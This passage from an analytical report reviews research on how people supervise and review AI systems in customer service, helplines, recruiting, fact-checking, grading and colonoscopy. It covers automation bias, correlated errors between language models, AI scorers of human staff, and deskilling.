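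A modest difference remains at Taobao after these objections. Workers wrote about a tenth less to frustrated customers and were less likely to take the initiative, although these customers' problems were more likely to remain unsolved. This is fairly good evidence that people act differently when they take over a frustrated customer from an AI, but much weaker evidence that they have stopped trying, because some may have correctly judged that more messages wouldn't help.

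The pay rule was the same for every type of escalation, so pay alone can't explain the difference, but it could have contributed. Suppose a worker handles one chat at a time and earns $1 per chat. Six-minute chats bring in $10 an hour and twelve-minute chats only $5. Emotional escalations made chats much longer, and without a quality bonus, workers had a financial reason to finish them quickly. Alibaba could test this by applying the quality bonus to a random half of takeovers and comparing how workers treat frustrated customers in each half.

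### Early and late takeovers

Wang and colleagues argue that the timing of a takeover matters more than who starts it. Workers put in similar effort after technical escalations, which an algorithm prompted, and after takeovers they started themselves. Both kinds tended to happen early, before customers had become very frustrated.

But nobody randomised the timing of takeovers. An algorithm that detects frustration can't send an alert until the customer is frustrated, so late takeovers and angry customers nearly always came together. Workers could also choose which chats to rescue, and they may have picked those that looked easiest to save. To separate these explanations, a company could make the algorithm more sensitive in a random half of chats. If earlier alerts made workers try harder and fewer customers came back as a result, the timing itself would matter. The more sensitive algorithm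 would also lead to more interruptions for customers who were happy.

Supervisors could also catch problems earlier by watching more closely, but they started only 19% of the takeovers at Taobao. The experiment measured their effort only after a takeover, so it can't show whether they read the AI's chats carefully and saw no reason to step in, or left the monitoring to the algorithms.

At the helpline, that earlier attention could matter more than anything that happens after an alert. The tenant with the faulty boiler isn't angry and has asked for an ordinary repair, so algorithms like Taobao's, which look for frustration or requests beyond the chatbot's abilities, would probably not send an alert. Only a supervisor who was already reading the conversation would notice the tenant's headaches.

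### Better service on other chats

The workers who supervised the AI gave slightly better service on the chats they handled alone. Customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher, and they were about 2% shorter. Workers switched away from each chat 0.15 fewer times and spent six seconds less on other things while it was open. The average time away was about 213 seconds, so this was a small change in attention.

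The rise in ratings affected far more customers than the fall, though. In every 1,000 chats, workers handled about 942 alone, and ratings for those chats rose. The other 58 were eligible for the AI, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points on average. The gains add up to about 86 rating points and the losses to 24, which would raise the average for all chats by about 0.06. The researchers' direct estimate of that change was similar, at 0.055, but it wasn't statistically significant.

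Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the AI taking over part of the workload, which left people with more attention for everything else. Pay may also explain it, because workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone but not on the AI's chats, which gave them a financial reason to focus on their own. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Either way, the average customer may be slightly better off while the people the AI fails are considerably worse off. A shop might reasonably accept that trade, but a helpline that looked only at average satisfaction could make it without noticing, and might miss a gas leak as a result.

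### Specialised or mixed roles

An organisation can have the same people supervise the AI and handle their own cases, as Taobao did, or split the work between two groups. Wang and colleagues think specialist supervisors might notice a customer's frustration earlier and step in more willingly. But specialists would spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed, and their other skills might erode. Lu told Tuck School of Business that few people would want such a job, and recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for those who do it.

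The experiment included no specialists, so their advantages are a prediction. It measured one benefit of the mixed role, better service on other chats, but only by comparison with workers who had no AI agent. Specialists who handled only the other chats might have improved as much or more, since they would have had no AI to supervise.

Mixed roles can also affect how people feel about their work. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked agents at a meal-delivery company to rate their mood at the end of each workday. After the company introduced AI suggestions for online chats, agents who worked only on chats felt better. Those who also answered phone calls or emails, where they had no AI, felt worse overall, and the drop came on days they weren't working on chats. The researchers think the AI raised these agents' expectations, which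 made work without it more disappointing.

This is a reason for caution about mixed roles, but it doesn't make a strong case for specialists in failed AI chats. The AI at the meal-delivery company made the agents' work easier, while specialists would get only the cases where an AI had made things harder. In interviews, agents said they found solving a customer's problem rewarding. Someone who takes over only when a customer is already furious may not get to do that often.

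## When reviewers accept the AI's mistakes

A responder who accepts the chatbot's mistaken "routine" label on the tenant's boiler case may not have read the transcript, a form of disengagement that researchers call automation complacency. Or they may have read it but given the label too much weight, a form of deference called automation bias. They may also have relied justifiably on a label that is nearly always right, in a case where it was wrong.

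*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the long history of research on these two problems in cockpits and control rooms. People became complacent when they had several tasks at once and their own work competed with the automated task for attention. Bias led people to miss problems that the machine hadn't flagged and to follow its advice when it was wrong. Experts and novices were prone to both problems. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent bias.

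Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that these problems, which researchers had usually treated as separate, overlap because both depend on attention. Their review is older than today's chatbots, but the workers at Taobao, who supervised an AI's chats while handling their own, were in the kind of situation where earlier studies had found complacency.

Justified reliance is easy to mistake for bias. Suppose each case has two possible answers, a responder working alone is right in 80% of cases, the chatbot is right in 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 230 times, and the chatbot will be right in 190 of those. A responder who can't tell which 190 those are will therefore be right most often by always following the chatbot, even though this means accepting all 50 of the chatbot's mistakes.

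Being right as often as possible isn't always the best aim, though. The responder is right in 17% of the disagreements, and in the earlier example, where missing a danger was nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance of danger was enough to justify sending help. So following the chatbot could be reasonable for a dispute about an appointment but wrong for a possible gas leak.

How often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of how carefully they check its work or how many of its mistakes they catch. Suppose a chatbot mislabels 5 of 100 cases. One responder overrides those five labels, and another overrides five correct labels at random. Both agree with the chatbot 95% of the time, but the first catches every mistake and the second catches none. A responder who accepts every label without reading the cases will agree 100% of the time, and so will a careful responder when the chatbot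 makes no mistakes.

### Better AI and less effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, asked whether a better AI makes people try less. In his model, a recruiter sees an AI's prediction about a job candidate and can either follow it or make an effort to find out the truth. Suppose the recruiter finds the effort worthwhile only if following the AI carries more than a 20% risk of a mistake. When the prediction has a 70% chance of being right, the recruiter investigates and always decides correctly. When it has a 90% chance, the recruiter follows it and is wrong 10% of the time. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, although a perfect one would lead to no mistakes.

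The recruiter in this model isn't biased. Following an AI that is 90% sure is worth 0.9 to them on average, and investigating is worth 0.8. The employer loses out because it wants correct decisions and doesn't have to make the effort itself, as in the contracting paradox. The model also assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which makes human effort look more valuable than it usually is.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 résumés for a job that required mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a perfect one, or none, and told them how accurate theirs was. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table covers the last 32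 résumés, after recruiters had some practice, and adjusts for differences between recruiters.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI. But those with the 85% AI spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. So there is clearer evidence that the weaker AI made people take longer than that the stronger one made them put in less effort. Recruiters in each group clicked to open parts of a résumé about equally often, so the extra time went into thinking or hesitating, not into looking at more information.

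The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant.

People also adjust their effort from case to case. In the first stage of an online experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, with a bonus for accuracy. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, of how likely each statement was to be true. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true.

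This drop in effort did little harm. In a second stage, people used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the AI's predictions and for 69% when they didn't, yet they were right more often with the predictions (72.3% against 68.9%). Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance that people's own information, excluding what they learned from the AI, pointed to the right answer. The lost effort reduced this chance by only 0.1 percentage points on average, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI predicted with high confidence were false. People seem to have mostly saved effort where it would have helped little.

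### Too much trust or too little?

The fact-checkers would have been right more often if they had followed the AI whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. They reduced their effort when the AI was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight. Too much trust in the AI doesn't explain this on its own, because it would have led them to copy the AI's confident answers.

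The main reason was that people were overconfident in their own knowledge. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters also overrode the AI too often. Those with the 85%-accurate AI rejected its advice for 26% of résumés, although it was wrong about only 15%, so they overturned correct advice for at least 11% of résumés even if they caught every mistake. They made the right decision 74% of the time, but would have done so about 85% of the time by always following the AI.

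Professionals can make the same mistake in their own field. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists seem to have distrusted the AI, while the fact-checkers overrated themselves. Either way, a helpline that worries only about responders deferring to the AI could overlook the cases where they change its correct labels.

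This problem may grow as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would judge 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. If people saw its predictions and made every final decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. They assume that people would respond to the newer model's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's.

People can give an AI too little weight on average and still accept some kinds of mistake too readily. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a deliberately wrong grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the grade was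 too generous. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked them to enter their own.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and about 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference. That estimate was imprecise, but a direct comparison confirmed that the label mattered more for harsh grades than for lenient ones.

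Most of the error that teachers left in place had nothing to do with AI. They were still 1.4 points off when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, even though the answers they saw were already marked. A manager who saw results only from teachers who were told the mistake was an AI's might blame all of the error on automation bias.

Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is mixed. A statistical analysis linked much of the effect to teachers' ratings of the AI's ability, but the teachers gave those ratings after choosing their grades. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when its grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

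The experiment shows that people may accept an AI's mistakes more readily in one direction than in the other. A helpline should therefore test wrong "routine" labels and wrong "urgent" labels separately. It isn't obvious which, if either, responders would treat like a harsh grade.

### The cost of correcting the AI

Accepting an AI's answer usually takes one click, while changing it may take several steps. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work matters. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the mistakes. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct. A randomly chosen half also had to type in the right figure whenever they said the AI was wrong.

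*Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*) emphasises in its published abstract that people who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct figures and judged slightly more figures correctly overall (68% against 66%). After adjustment for people's characteristics, there was no clear difference in accuracy.

Complaints about false alarms can have a similar effect, by making responders want more evidence before they act. The extra work may have discouraged people from flagging a figure on a vague suspicion, and some of those suspicions were right. At a helpline, where a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, having fewer false alarms but more missed dangers would be worse even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same. Requiring responders to justify every change of label on a form could have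 this effect.

People may not have been able to recognise many of the mistakes they accepted. They corrected 82% of the figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they corrected only 31% of the figures where they had to understand the reporting rules to see the mistake. Someone who doesn't know the rule will miss the error however carefully they read, so accepting a wrong answer isn't always deference to the AI.

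Beck and colleagues also offered some people a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it had no clear effect. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of getting it, so this doesn't contradict *When Thinking Pays Off*, where targeted bonuses improved results. Whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong didn't matter either.

People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Distrust was a good strategy in this experiment because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. The finding is therefore not a reason for a helpline to hire sceptics. GPT-4o's confident predictions, by contrast, were mostly right, and people would have done better to trust them more.

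### Mistakes that almost never happen

Mistakes were common in all the experiments where people reviewed an AI's suggestions. Every grade the teachers saw was wrong, and the two imperfect AIs that recruiters used were wrong 15% and 25% of the time. A helpline's chatbot might be wrong in only 5% or 0.5% of cases. People who know an AI is often wrong have more reason to stay alert, so reviewers may have done better in these experiments than they would at a helpline.

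Research on visual search gives another reason to expect this. In these experiments, people look for a target among other objects, much as airport security staff look for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Participants miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. This happens without any AI, so it doesn't depend on trusting a machine. People who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner or want stronger evidence before they report a target.

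Suppose responders who read every transcript catch 90% of the chatbot's mistakes when it is wrong in 5% of cases, but only 70% when it is wrong in 0.5%. In 10,000 cases, the chatbot's mistakes fall from 500 to 50, and the mistakes that responders miss fall from 50 to 15. The better chatbot still makes the public safer, but missed mistakes fall by 70%, less than the 90% fall in the chatbot's mistakes.

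These numbers are invented, and reading a conversation may not work exactly like searching an image. But the finding suggests that even responders who check every case out of a sense of duty may catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare.

### Would an AI scorer make people defer more?

None of the people in these experiments had an AI score their decisions to override another AI. There is an argument that such scoring would make them defer more, which has three premises:

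1. The AI scorer makes some of the same mistakes as the front-line AI.
2. It therefore marks some correct overrides as faults.
3. Responders learn from these marks to stop overriding.

Suppose a responder overrides the chatbot's label ten times and is right eight times. If the scorer makes the same mistake as the chatbot in four of those eight cases, it will mark six overrides as faults, although only two were. The responder's measured accuracy on overrides will then be 40% instead of 80%.

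If each credit adds a point and each fault subtracts one, these overrides should score +6 but instead score −2. When the scorer shares more than three-eighths of the errors this responder corrects, overriding lowers the responder's score on average and accepting the label raises it.

| Situation | If the responder overrides | If the responder accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is wrong and the scorer makes the same mistake | Fault | Credit |
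| Chatbot is wrong and the scorer notices | Credit | Fault |
| Chatbot is right and the scorer agrees | Fault | Credit |

A responder who wants a high score has to predict which response the scorer will rate highly, and that may not be the response the caller needs. But a scorer that detects most of the chatbot's mistakes would reward correct overrides and discourage deference. The argument depends on how many mistakes the scorer and the chatbot share.

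### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

There is good evidence that language models, the kind of AI behind most current chatbots, often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, including 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

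Using a scorer from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between the two models. That pair was extreme, but models in general often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

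More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right.

However, a scorer could share fewer than 87% of a chatbot's mistakes, because the figure covers only models that were wrong, and a scorer might be right where the chatbot was wrong. Suppose the chatbot makes 100 mistakes, and the scorer is also wrong in 40 of those cases and gives the same wrong answer in 87% of the 40. The two systems then share about 35 of the 100 mistakes, just below the three-eighths at which overriding starts to lower the score in the example. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so very few mistakes were common to all of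 them.

A scorer may also have better evidence than the chatbot had. If the responder asks about the headaches and the tenant says that they stop outdoors, the scorer can read that answer in the transcript. The scorer is more likely to repeat the chatbot's mistake when the responder changes the label because of something they know but don't write down. All three studies used test questions, not conversations, so they don't show how many mistakes the helpline's two systems would share.

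### Would responders stop overriding?

Shared mistakes matter only if the scorer judges responders' overrides. A scorer that checks for a greeting and a confirmed address won't mark a changed label as a fault, although it may penalise the time the responder spent on it. Long Beach lets supervisors change the software's answers, so a supervisor there could restore credit for a good decision. But a supervisor who checks an AI's scores is also reviewing an AI, and may accept its mistakes for the same reasons responders do. A helpline could find out how often supervisors do this by having experts judge a sample of responders' overrides without seeing the scores.

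The premise that responders would learn to stop overriding the AI is untested. The closest evidence is Beck and colleagues' finding that people flagged fewer figures when they had to type a correction. If that small extra effort changed their behaviour, a mark against them at work might well do so too. Tennis umpires also changed their close calls once players could expose a mistake, even though the umpires' ratings weren't at stake.

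Some evidence also suggests that responders would resist the feedback. The debt collectors who believed an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less, and responders might likewise dismiss a fault they think was marked wrongly. The fact-checkers were overconfident, and people who are sure of their own judgement may blame the scorer. Crisis counsellors in Missouri said they stretched the limits on call length when a caller needed it.

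Responders might also see too few mistakes to learn from. If the chatbot is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a responder who handles 30 cases a day sees a mistake about once every seven working days. Even a responder who caught every mistake would need nearly 11 weeks to make eight correct overrides. With a 5% error rate, the same eight would take a little over five working days. Responders should therefore learn fastest from the scorer's marks where the chatbot is least reliable, unless they hear from colleagues that changing a label is risky.

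A training exercise could test this without putting callers at risk. All responders would handle the same cases, including some that the chatbot had labeled incorrectly. Half of the responders, chosen at random, would receive scores based on the correct answers, and the other half would receive scores based on answers that repeated some of the chatbot's mistakes. If the second group then overrode fewer wrong labels in new cases than the first, the scores would have made them more deferential to the chatbot.

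The new cases should include both mistakes that the scorer can recognise and mistakes that it can't, because responders may learn which overrides the scorer credits. If the responder in the example learned this and made only the four credited overrides, the share of overrides counted as correct would rise from 40% to 100%, but the number of mistakes caught would fall from eight to four.

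## Whether responders lose or gain skill

A responder who misses the danger in the boiler case may have lost the skill of recognising it, may never have learned it, or may have the skill but not be using it. Practice can restore a lost skill and teaching can supply a missing one, but neither helps a responder who knows the signs and doesn't look for them.

Results on live cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Responders would also need to read transcripts of comparable cases before and after they start working with the chatbot, each time without its labels and without time pressure. The table shows invented results for the share of hidden dangers that three responders recognise.

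| What happened | Exercise before the chatbot | Exercise now | Live cases now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Never acquired it | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has it but doesn't use it | 90% | 90% | 60% |

The exercise has to matter to the people who take it, because a responder who doesn't try will look like one who has lost the skill. The later transcripts should be new but as hard as the first ones. A group that never worked with the chatbot should take both exercises too, since skills also change for other reasons. Recruits who joined after the chatbot arrived have no earlier result, so the helpline would have to compare them with earlier recruits at the same point in their careers.

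### What automation does to practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers usually left operators responsible for abnormal conditions, but automation removed the routine work that had kept them in practice. As a result, operators were less prepared to take over when something went wrong.

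This argument applies only partly to the helpline, because its responders still handle cases all day. Suppose a fifth of the 100,000 contacts are hard and the chatbot closes 30,000 routine ones. Hard cases rise from 20% to 29% of the contacts that reach people. If the helpline cuts its staff from 15 to 11, so that each person still handles about 30 contacts a day, a responder gets roughly nine hard cases a day instead of six, and so gets more practice at cases that are obviously hard. Specialists who only supervised the chatbot would be more like Bainbridge's operators.

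Responders may, however, get less practice at spotting dangers that look routine. Suppose 2,000 contacts a year are about boilers and 10 of those mention symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning. With 15 responders and no chatbot, each responder would see such a case about once every 18 months. If the chatbot closes 80% of boiler contacts, including eight of the dangerous ones, each of the 11 remaining responders would see one about every five and a half years. The eight closed cases are the more urgent problem, but the responders also lose most of their chances to learn from such cases.

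Experience of ordinary cases may also help responders notice hidden dangers. Someone who has booked hundreds of boiler repairs knows what tenants usually say, so a mention of headaches could stand out. Responders who joined before the chatbot have that experience, but new recruits will get much less of it. If it does help, the helpline may not discover the gap in skill until its longer-serving staff leave.

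### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get less cancer later.

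Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

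The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of about a fifth, or 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

This study is close to the ideal test because it measured the same doctors' unaided performance before and after exposure to the AI. But it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and the patients differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so busier or more tired doctors might have missed more.

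This objection is weaker than it looks because the increase may not have meant longer hours for the doctors. Poland suspended its national screening programme for bowel cancer in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have replaced screening examinations with diagnostic ones.

The objection about patient selection is stronger for the same reason. People who had been on a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60, and the fall remained. But the centres recorded no reason for 37% of the examinations, so the adjustment couldn't fully account for why people came.

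The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, no better than the 28.4% before they had any AI. Randomised trials typically find that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. A change in the patients could explain why detection was low whether the AI was on or off, but so could a general decline in doctors' attentiveness.

Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. At the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12 percentage points. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer. The number found per examination didn't change, but they were too rare for the comparison to rule out a loss.

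### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that Osmani doubted such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argued that natural changes over time were unlikely to explain their results, because experienced doctors' skills rarely change much over a short period. But that stability is also a reason to doubt that the AI had eroded those skills so quickly.

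The researchers' explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors still have the skill but are making less effort. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been useful because hurried examinations would suggest less effort.

In a letter with the same title as the original article, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a third explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. A doctor might spend less time searching each image for growths and more time making sure the camera reaches every part of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent or wrong. In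 reply, the original researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

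| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it arrived, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the less experienced doctors' patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the fall in Poland may have been a temporary effect that fades after doctors stop using AI. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days.

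A quick recovery would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill. However, the trial compared averages for whole phases, which don't show how quickly doctors recovered. Ten of the 13 Norwegian doctors also performed at least 47 examinations after the AI was removed, which gave them time to get back into practice. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at the first few examinations after the AI is removed. Doctors who had lost skill should start badly and improve, while those who had only become less attentive could recover almost at once.

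The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors even when it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it. Their results were also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors' last phase came on average almost two years after their first examination in the trial. They might have improved over that time without any AI, so a flat result could mean they missed learning they would otherwise have done.

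An effect that disappears when the AI is removed could still be serious for a helpline that has no plans to remove its chatbot. If responders recognise fewer dangers while the chatbot is there, callers are less safe even though the loss is reversible. Reversibility does affect the choice of remedy, because a helpline that mistook lost attention for lost skill would spend money on the wrong training.

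### Finding more and missing what matters

A longer study in Japan had similar results to the Norwegian trial, but its data also give a reason for caution about how skill is measured. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had high detection rates at the start continued to improve.

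A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors without AI found significantly more adenomas larger than 5 millimetres, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while the examination became worse at preventing cancer. The letter also warns that doctors could game the detection rate.

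The difference in cancers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the patients may have differed in ways that the matching missed. Invasive cancers are often large enough to see without help, so more people with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI. A randomised trial could rule this out.

A helpline could make the same mistake with its own exercise. If the transcripts contained mostly minor problems, such as a wrong address, a responder's overall score could rise from 60% to 80% while they got worse at noticing the few serious dangers. The exercise therefore needs enough serious cases to score them separately.

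All these studies apply to a helpline only by analogy. The AI didn't take the easy patients, so doctors still performed every examination, and it didn't rate the doctors. The studies show what can happen when an AI helps people look for something, but not what happens when it takes over most of the ordinary cases.

### Counsellors who practise with AI

AI can also build skill. Louie and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly divided 94 novice counsellors into two groups for a 75-minute online session. Everyone practised on patients simulated by a language model. One group also received AI feedback, based on established counselling principles, on how they had handled the conversation.

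Practice without feedback had mixed effects. The simulated patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, and the counsellors learned to make fewer inappropriate ones. But the patients didn't respond differently when a counsellor showed empathy, and the counsellors became less empathetic unless they got AI feedback.

People seem to learn whatever their practice rewards, even when the practice is meant to improve their general skill. People who practise with a simulated patient that doesn't respond to empathy learn to leave it out. Feedback can correct this if the designers know which skill is missing and the software can detect it.

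The experiment is good evidence that AI feedback can affect how novices acquire a skill. Similarly, new agents in the European call centre gained most from AI-based coaching. A single session can't show whether the benefit lasts for months or carries over to real callers. The experiment also provides little evidence about experienced counsellors, who may have less to gain and more habits to change.

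### The LyssnCrisis trial

LyssnCrisis is an AI scorer for calls to the 988 crisis line. A trial of it comes closer to a responder's real job because it involves working counsellors at ProtoCall Services, an Oregon company that answers such calls. According to the trial record on Syfrah (2024), the software scored every call for four weeks but gave counsellors no feedback. Half of them, chosen at random, then got AI feedback for 12 weeks, while the others continued with ordinary supervision and got the feedback afterwards.

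The trial finished in October 2025 with 81 participants, according to *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling*, a copy of its entry in the US trial registry. Lyssn, which makes the software, sponsored it and doesn't appear to have published the results, so the trial is not yet evidence that AI scoring improves crisis counselling.

One main measure of counsellors' skill is the AI's own score. It covers empathy, active listening and whether the counsellor asked any of seven key questions about suicide risk, such as whether the caller has a plan. Counsellors who see these scores for 12 weeks may score higher because they have learned to help callers, or because they have learned which phrases the software counts as empathy.

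The other main measure of how calls went is a survey of callers about whether their distress changed and how helpful the call was. This measure is more independent, so higher ratings from callers in the feedback group would be much better evidence than higher AI scores alone. But counsellors help administer the survey, so they may be more likely to offer it after calls that went well.

The planned design also can't show whether counsellors keep what they learn. To find out, Lyssn would have to switch off the feedback, keep scoring calls and check whether the improvement lasted. If counsellors stopped asking the risk questions as soon as the feedback ended, it would have changed their effort more than their skill.

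### What feedback can teach

AI feedback is most likely to train skills that come up often and are easy to detect in a conversation, such as asking follow-up questions. A responder who handles 30 contacts a day for 220 days has 6,600 conversations a year, and the AI scorer can comment on each one where they missed a follow-up question. Nobody has tested this prediction at a helpline with a chatbot, but it fits the evidence from novice counsellors and call-centre agents.

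The same reasoning suggests that responders will learn little from a scorer about dangers that look routine. In the boiler example, each responder sees the warning signs about once every five and a half years. The scorer could help only if it recognised the danger, and it too may have had few examples to learn from. If it doesn't recognise the danger, a responder who books an ordinary repair gets a good score, learns nothing from the mistake and may even become more confident in their judgement.

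Many skills lie between these extremes, and better software could score some of them. In 2023, the companies behind LyssnCrisis hoped it would detect when a counsellor didn't follow up on a caller's hint that they wished they would never wake up, according to ProtoCall Services' *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI*. Counsellors would learn from such feedback to notice hints, which is much closer to judgement than reading out a list of questions.

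Researchers at Cornell University and Crisis Text Line, a text-based crisis service, have developed a way to follow such a skill over time. *Cornell researchers track how crisis counselors learn from difficult conversations* (2026) describes their software, which examines how volunteer counsellors respond when a conversation starts to deteriorate. The researchers aim to find people who need more training and support. Comparing similar difficult moments is fairer than comparing whole calls, because it depends less on who gets the hardest callers. But it works only when the difficulty shows in the conversation. It would miss the case of the tenant with the faulty boiler, who stays polite throughout a conversation that ends well.

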